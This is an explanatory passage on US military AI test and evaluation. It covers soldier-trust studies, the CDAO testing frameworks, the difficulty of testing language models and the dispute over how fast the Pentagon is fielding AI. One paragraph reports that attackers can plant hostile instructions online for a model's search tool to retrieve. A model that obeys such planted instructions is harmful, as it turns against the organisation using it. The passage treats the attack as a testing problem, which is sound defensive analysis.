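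Calibrated trust means that people rely on a system as much as its abilities justify. It differs from classifier calibration because a soldier can rely too much on a model whose confidence scores are well calibrated, for instance by ignoring those scores. No established standards for testing calibrated trust existed in April 2024, when Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* described the center.

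CaTE published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an independent research log, lists its authors as Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice. Mellinger and Justice also wrote the SEI post that called the randomness of machine learning a myth. The guidebook covers both the weapon's trustworthiness and its operator's trust in it. A later report, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), advises development teams on collecting and preparing data, the stage at which a team would decide how many night images to include.

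The most detailed public account of CaTE's research with soldiers comes from the Army. The Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey had the job of working out how to measure soldiers' trust in armed AI systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
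| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Soldiers planned two attacks with no robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and in 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Experienced soldiers watched four drone capabilities over two days |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Soldiers used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Soldiers fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 of them trained with and deployed an armed drone |
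| Engineering integration event | 23 | Soldiers used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from drones and 6 trained with an armed four-legged robot |

The researchers gave out trust questionnaires at the events, often several times, to see how answers changed with experience. The platoon with the armed drone answered before training, after training, and after each of two mission levels. They also spent a month with soldiers, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned and fought. The researchers used problems from the early exercises to make the virtual environment more realistic.

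The equipment often failed. The live-fire drone exercise stopped when all three drones were broken. The armed robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers working with it adjusted the weapon's aim and finished a round of practice. The failures made the planned comparison harder, but the researchers also saw them as useful, since soldiers in a war will have to decide whether to trust equipment that breaks.

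The questionnaire had problems as well. The team wrote its own because existing ones relied mainly on civilians or on young personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations. Some questions compared the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, at tasks such as giving covering fire. Using data from three events with 67 participants, the team ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly, and found four groups. Three of them covered whether the device works and follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth didn't make sense, because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

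Even a perfect questionnaire would not show that a weapon works. Soldiers can trust a system that often fails, or distrust a good one because they saw it fail once. If testers treated high trust as a success, they could approve unreliable weapons because soldiers trust them.

Calibrated trust is supposed to avoid this by comparing trust with performance. Suppose the vehicle model labels 100 night images and gets 87 right. A soldier who accepts every label makes 13 mistakes, while one who rechecks every image catches the mistakes but saves no work. A soldier with calibrated trust would know that the model does worse at night than during the day and check more of its night labels. To measure this, testers need to know how often the model was right and when the soldier relied on it, neither of which they can learn from a questionnaire alone.

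The Army study was designed to collect some of this. The virtual environment recorded how soldiers performed and how much they relied on the equipment, and the live-fire groups used drones with different levels of success. But Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data and did not report whether trust had followed performance. The reply to the objection is therefore sound in principle, but the study has not yet shown that testers can measure calibrated trust.

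Besides calibrated trust, the department would need a minimum standard of reliability. If a drone fails half the time and soldiers correctly refuse to depend on it, their trust is well calibrated, but the drone is still no use to them.

### The CDAO's testing frameworks

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was also working on testing at the time. The department formed the CDAO in 2022 by combining the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the chief data officer's organisation, the Defense Digital Service and the Advana data platform. The CDAO did not sponsor CaTE, and it was separate from the research and engineering office until the department moved it under that office in 2025.

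In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) summarises what each one covers:

- AI model testing evaluates the model and its data, taking account of the system and the mission.
- Systems integration testing covers whether the model works reliably and securely with the rest of the system.
- Human systems integration testing is about whether the AI helps people understand their surroundings, make decisions and carry out their missions.
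- Operational testing puts the system through representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries.

The vehicle model could pass one kind of test and fail another. It might label night images well on a developer's computer but run too slowly on a drone, which is an integration problem. It might run quickly enough but produce so many alerts that an analyst ignores them, which is a human systems problem. The frameworks therefore partly overlap with MLTE and CaTE, though MLTE provides software for developers to record evidence and the frameworks describe what testers should consider.

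The CDAO wanted monitoring to continue after fielding. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) gave two reasons: testers can't try every operating condition, and many AI systems and their uses keep changing. The 2024 model framework includes drift monitoring. The office's readiness page, *Testing and Evaluation*, calls for continuous monitoring throughout a capability's operational life. Organisations are supposed to check whether they have the tools for this, use the results to improve their models, and have clear signs for when to retire a capability.

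These are questions for self-assessment, and an organisation can answer "no" and still field its system. They also don't solve the funding problem that DIU found in 2022, though the CDAO offers shared testing software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which could reduce each programme's costs. The CDAO called the frameworks a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks.

There is little public evidence that SEI worked directly with the CDAO on testing. The CDAO did not mention SEI when it announced the frameworks, and Carnegie Mellon University did not mention the CDAO in its account of CaTE. The closest connection is that Sablon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that her office had been working "very closely" with the CDAO, which she hoped could take CaTE's work on standards further. She was describing cooperation between two Pentagon offices, and did not say that SEI had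 worked for the CDAO. SEI may have done so without announcing it, but this evidence does not support crediting Gaston or his division with the CDAO's frameworks.

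## Since 2025: testing language models while fielding speeds up

In February 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which sponsors SEI, published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which Jordan and Sparrow presented that June. Much of the guidebook agrees with Gaston's 2021 slides, but it leaves the testing of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to later editions. Ten months after the guidebook was published, the Department of Defense offered language models to its entire workforce.

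### The guidebook and Gaston's 2021 argument

The department wrote that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. A model's outputs are unpredictable in practice, a small change in the input can alter them, and they depend in complicated ways on the training data. Some models are also opaque. Gaston's table on machine learning lists both "opaque" and "unpredictable". The department also kept his distinction between programmed and learned behaviour, writing that AI made of human-written rules, such as a conventional grammar checker, is "just software" and that standard software tests work for it.

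The department wanted testing throughout development, starting with early research and prototypes. Gaston asks in his slides where testing belongs but gives no written answer there. Under the department's approach, testers would help write testable requirements and advise on how troops should use the system. In the earlier example of the vehicle model, a tester who joined at the start could ask how often the unit flies at night. The team could then collect more night images or limit the model to daytime missions, and either would be cheaper than finding the problem after delivery.

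A tester who has helped to shape a system for two years may be reluctant to fail it, so the department still needs operational testers who had no part in the design.

The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. For example, an engineer might prove that no brightness change below a certain size can alter the model's label for a particular image. Testing 1,000 brightness levels could not rule out a failure at another level. But the proof would cover only brightness, so the model could still fail on camouflage.

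The guidebook shows that by 2025 the department's developmental testers accepted the main points of Gaston's argument, but it does not show that he influenced them. The department described the guidebook as the current consensus of its test community, and the National Academies committee had reached similar conclusions in 2023. The agreement is also weaker support for Gaston than agreement from an unconnected organisation would be, because the office that published the guidebook also sponsors his institute.

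### Why language models are harder to test

A tester can check the vehicle model by comparing its label for each image with the right answer. A language model's summary of a long intelligence report is harder to check, because the model could write many different good summaries, or a bad one that reads just as well. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) describes this difficulty in a study of models that write plans for medical research data. No established standard existed for scoring the plans, so the researchers used automated comparison with reference documents and had experts review the plans.

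Expert reviews are slow, so many testers now have one language model grade another's answers. *SALUTE* (2026), a defence benchmark, checked such a grader against two people with defence experience, who scored three models' answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. The human and automated scores ranked the answers similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.78 to 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

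That is good support for using the grader to choose between models, but weaker support for using it to set a pass mark, because this kind of correlation ignores the absolute scores. If the grader gave every answer 20 points too many, the correlation would be the same, but a model that deserved 65 would clear a pass mark of 80.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. Suppose a model leaves a vital fact out of 2% of its summaries, at random. A tester who checks 50 summaries has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no such omission. With 150 summaries the chance falls to about 5%, but someone has to read 150 reports closely enough to notice what is missing.

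The supplier may then replace the model. The department can insist on a fixed file from a contractor, but the supplier of a commercial service may decide which version runs. Commey (2026) points out in *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* that outputs are sensitive to changes in the prompt (the instructions and material the model receives) as well as the model. So even if the supplier keeps the model fixed, an engineer who rewrites the instructions has changed the system, and the old test result may no longer apply. A contract could require the supplier to keep the old version running while testers check the new one, but the old version may lack a security fix.

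Other problems appear only when a model is part of a larger system. David Schulker and Matthew Walsh, data scientists at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), discussed one in an October 2025 podcast. According to SEI, an attacker can leave hostile instructions on the internet for a model's search tool to find, and even a model running on an organisation's own computers is vulnerable. Testers who tried the model without its search tool would miss the attack.

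To fit a model on a small computer, engineers often compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decision-making, covers this compression, legal compliance, poor-quality information and the model's use of explicit reasoning. The researchers found that all four strongly affected reliability, so a score from a data centre may not hold for a compressed copy in a vehicle with a bad radio link. They also concluded that the ability to evaluate military language models had not kept up with their deployment.

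### SEI's evaluation library and the case for realistic tasks

SEI's main public response to these problems is ELM, a library for evaluating language models. SEI says it gives teams whose systems must work reliably, from customer service chatbots to intelligence analysis tools, a repeatable process they can extend, in place of ad hoc evaluation. Copies of SEI's description differ on whether ELM stands for Expanding Large Language Model Metrics or Evaluating Large Language Models. Violet Turri, lead author on the 2022 paper on measuring AI beyond accuracy, led the team that built the library, and she discussed it in June 2026 with Katie Robinson, a design researcher at SEI. Turri's team works in Gaston's division, but SEI does not credit him with the library.

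SEI's description is too general to set out the framework step by step. Commey gives a four-stage workflow, separate from SEI's, that shows what a repeatable evaluation can involve. For the intelligence summaries, it might work like this:

1. Define: analysts choose a set of reports and mark the facts that any summary must include.
2. Test: the team runs the model on every report several times and counts missing or invented facts.
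3. Diagnose: the team looks for patterns, such as more mistakes on long reports or on reports with tables.
4. Fix: the team changes the prompt, the model or the surrounding software, then runs the whole set again in case a fix for long reports has made short ones worse.

When the supplier updates the model, the team can repeat the second stage with the same reports. The team also needs to add new reports from time to time. Otherwise, developers may gradually tune the system to the existing ones, which would raise its score without improving its performance in the field.

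SEI's other work on this includes a quality model for machine learning components, which Grace Lewis and her colleagues discussed in September 2026. It covers generative AI as well as older kinds of model. SEI said the quality model was needed because many AI components never get past the prototype stage, since they don't meet the quality expectations of the whole system. Lewis had made a similar point about MLTE.

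Teams also have to decide which tasks to put in the test. SEI and OpenAI recommended real and complex scenarios in a 2024 white paper on cybersecurity, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*. Such scenarios can reveal differences that general benchmarks miss. For example, two models might tie on a general benchmark index. But if a team gave both models the same 100 intelligence reports from its own work, analysts grading the summaries by hand might accept 80 from one model and only 60 from the other.

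A buyer with only the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. On another unit's reports the gap might be smaller or reversed, so each team needs to test on tasks from its own work. Language models can also favour their own output when grading, so a team that automates grading should check the results against human scores.

The department has few realistic tests of its own. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes proper benchmarking studies for national security as "few and far between" and proposes that academics and non-profits help build a shared set.

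### Reorganisation and faster fielding

While researchers were working on these methods, the department, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, changed who tests and delivers its AI:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The department orders deep staff cuts at DOT&E, its operational test office |
| August 2025 | The department moves the CDAO under the research and engineering office |
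| 7 November 2025 | The department releases a strategy to speed up acquisition |
| December 2025 | The department launches GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI |
| October 2026 | The Army announces a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command |
| 18 November 2026 | The department renames the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office |

The cuts at DOT&E matter most for independent testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that the department had cut the office in half. DOT&E had wanted an operational test for each substantive AI update in critical systems, which would leave fewer people to oversee more tests. Automation could do some of their work, but someone still has to judge whether a test was realistic.

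The CDAO's move put its testing frameworks, the 2025 guidebook and CaTE under the same senior office. This should make it easier to agree on common methods. The move also makes one official responsible both for delivering AI quickly and for much of the guidance on testing it, so DOT&E's independence matters more than before.

GenAI.mil shows how fast the department can now move. CNAS, another Washington think tank, reports in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that the platform launched only 54 days after the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced it in an email as a platform for "every member" of the department. Some employees who saw the invitation pop up on their screens wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test, according to HSToday's *War Department Introduces Pentagon to New AI Tool*. By August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million active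 users, who had processed more than 11 million documents and built 100,000 custom agents, AI tools that carry out tasks for them.

These figures measure use of the platform, not how often its answers are right. If 0.1% of those documents led to a serious mistake, there would be about 11,000 mistakes. The consequences would depend on whether people were drafting routine emails or planning an operation.

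The Army's new command will combine several organisations, including the parent of the Armaments Center, which studied soldiers' trust in armed robots. Each of the Army's five corps will test autonomous equipment and make recommendations. Soldiers in ordinary units may find problems that a laboratory would miss, but these trials will replace independent operational tests only if someone sets the pass criteria beforehand and has the authority to reject the equipment.

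The CDAO's new name changes less. In its announcement, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Soldier Systems, 2026), the department promises that existing programmes will continue without interruption. The announcement does not mention testing.

### The standing of the 2020 principles

The department still treated its five ethical principles as current in February 2025. It wrote in the guidebook that they "certainly apply" even to systems with human-written rules, and it expected testers to help programmes follow them. But the guidebook is advice, and it came out before all the changes in the table. The principles are department policy, not law, so the department could replace or reinterpret them without asking Congress. It is uncertain how far they still bind anyone.

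GenAI.mil is a difficult case for the "reliable" principle, which calls for testing within well-defined uses. Unlike a model that only finds vehicles, a general assistant can be put to any use its users think of, and they have already built 100,000 agents. The department could still apply the principle by limiting what people may use the platform for and testing the riskiest uses first. Without such limits, testers would have no defined use to judge an agent against.

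### The dispute over speed

In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf also said that the department was signalling "much faster AI adoption without the rigorous processes" it had used since the 1980s. Judging from public test results, she thought that four commercial models the department was taking on would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work. She considered commercial models a greater safety and security risk than models built for military use. Her argument is strongest for targeting and planning, and weaker for office work, where a person can check a draft before anyone relies on it.

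Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the department's first AI chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other advanced software that needs continuous updating. If he is right, slowing down fielding would not be enough, because the department would also have to build new ways to test.

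Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now researches autonomous systems, warned at a conference that "warfighters are going to die" unless the department rebuilt some of its testing capability. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, she said that 36 fighter pilots had died in three years during her time in the Navy, all because of problems that testing could have found. Those pilots flew conventional aircraft, so their deaths show the harm poor testing can do, but not how often AI fails.

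Officials argue that the changes get useful tools to troops sooner. Cameron Stanley, head of the renamed CDAO, said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", and the office describes its job as delivering tools "at speed and scale". People outside the department also see delay as a problem. CSET's *Outpaced* (2026) calls the authorisation to operate, the security approval a federal system needs before use, a major barrier to getting secure systems to troops quickly. That complaint is about security paperwork, which the department could shorten without cutting operational tests.

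Faster fielding gets better tools to troops sooner, and early users can find faults that testers did not think of. The Pentagon's idea of continuous evaluation also supports fielding some systems earlier, since testing can continue after use begins. But this works only if someone monitors the system in service and can withdraw it, and monitoring was the department's weak point in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* offers a possible compromise, in which the department keeps adopting AI but makes repeated benchmarking a regular part of testing.

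Gaston has not publicly taken a side. His most recent known comments on testing are in the podcast of 29 September 2025, a half-hour conversation with Matt Butkovic, who runs the cyber risk and resilience programme at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). SEI's list of topics includes test and evaluation, the importance of hands-on experience with AI systems, and why the government "needs to continue partnering with industry". This suggests that Gaston favours working with companies, which both Khlaaf's critics and many advocates of stricter testing could accept. The list doesn't show what he thinks of the cuts at DOT&E, or how much testing he would want before the department fields a language model.

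Gaston's colleagues came closer to addressing the dispute in January 2026, when Carol Smith of his division and Brigid O'Hearn, who leads the Software Engineering Institute's (SEI) work on software policy for the department, discussed the new acquisition strategy on a podcast. SEI introduced the podcast by saying that getting AI to troops "requires disciplined AI Engineering". Gaston did not take part and has made no known public statement on testing in 2026.
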